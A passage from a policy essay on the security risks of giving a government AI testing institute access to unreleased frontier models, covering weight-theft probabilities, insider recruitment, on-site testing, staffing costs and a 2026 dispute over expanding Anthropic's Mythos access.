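### When the tester becomes a target

The two measures also affect each other. A larger institute would examine more unreleased models from more companies, and each testing agreement with a company would make the institute more attractive to spies.

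The risk depends on how the institute gets access to a model. The institute can send questions to a model that stays on the developer's servers. A spy who took over the institute's account could use the model, possibly with its safeguards off, and collect answers for distillation, but could not copy the weights. If the developer gave the institute a full copy, the institute would need defenses as strong as the developer's, because a thief would choose whichever copy was easier to reach.

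Suppose a company spends heavily on security and cuts the yearly chance that its model weights are stolen from 10 percent to 2 percent. It then gives a copy to a tester with a 10 percent yearly risk of theft. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is almost 12 percent, higher than before the spending. Some tests, such as retraining a model to see what it could do without its safeguards, work best with access to the weights. The institute could run these tests inside the developer's building to avoid making another copy.

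Knowledge is harder to contain. The institute's staff may learn about unpatched software flaws, weapons tests and the weaknesses of several competing models. A foreign intelligence service that recruited one of them could learn things that no single company knows. The institute would need the same staff checks, access limits and separation between projects that RAND recommends for developers.

Part of any funding increase should therefore go to protecting the institute before it takes on many more models. IFP's published breakdown has no separate line for this. A dozen security staff at IFP's rate would cost about $4 million a year, or 5 percent of the $84 million, not counting secure rooms and equipment. Starting the expansion with open-weight models would be safer.

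Better company security would slow testing. Anyone testing an SL5 developer's most sensitive models would have to work on site, with either an escort or top-level vetting. Government clearances might satisfy the vetting requirement, but an institute with a few dozen staff could not easily post people at five companies. Fist and colleagues' plan to place institute staff inside frontier developers would fit the on-site requirement, though the institute would need more staff.

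Good security could also let developers share dangerous models with more defenders. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Tighter control of customer accounts might have met the security concern, but Anthropic would still have needed enough chips to serve the added organizations.
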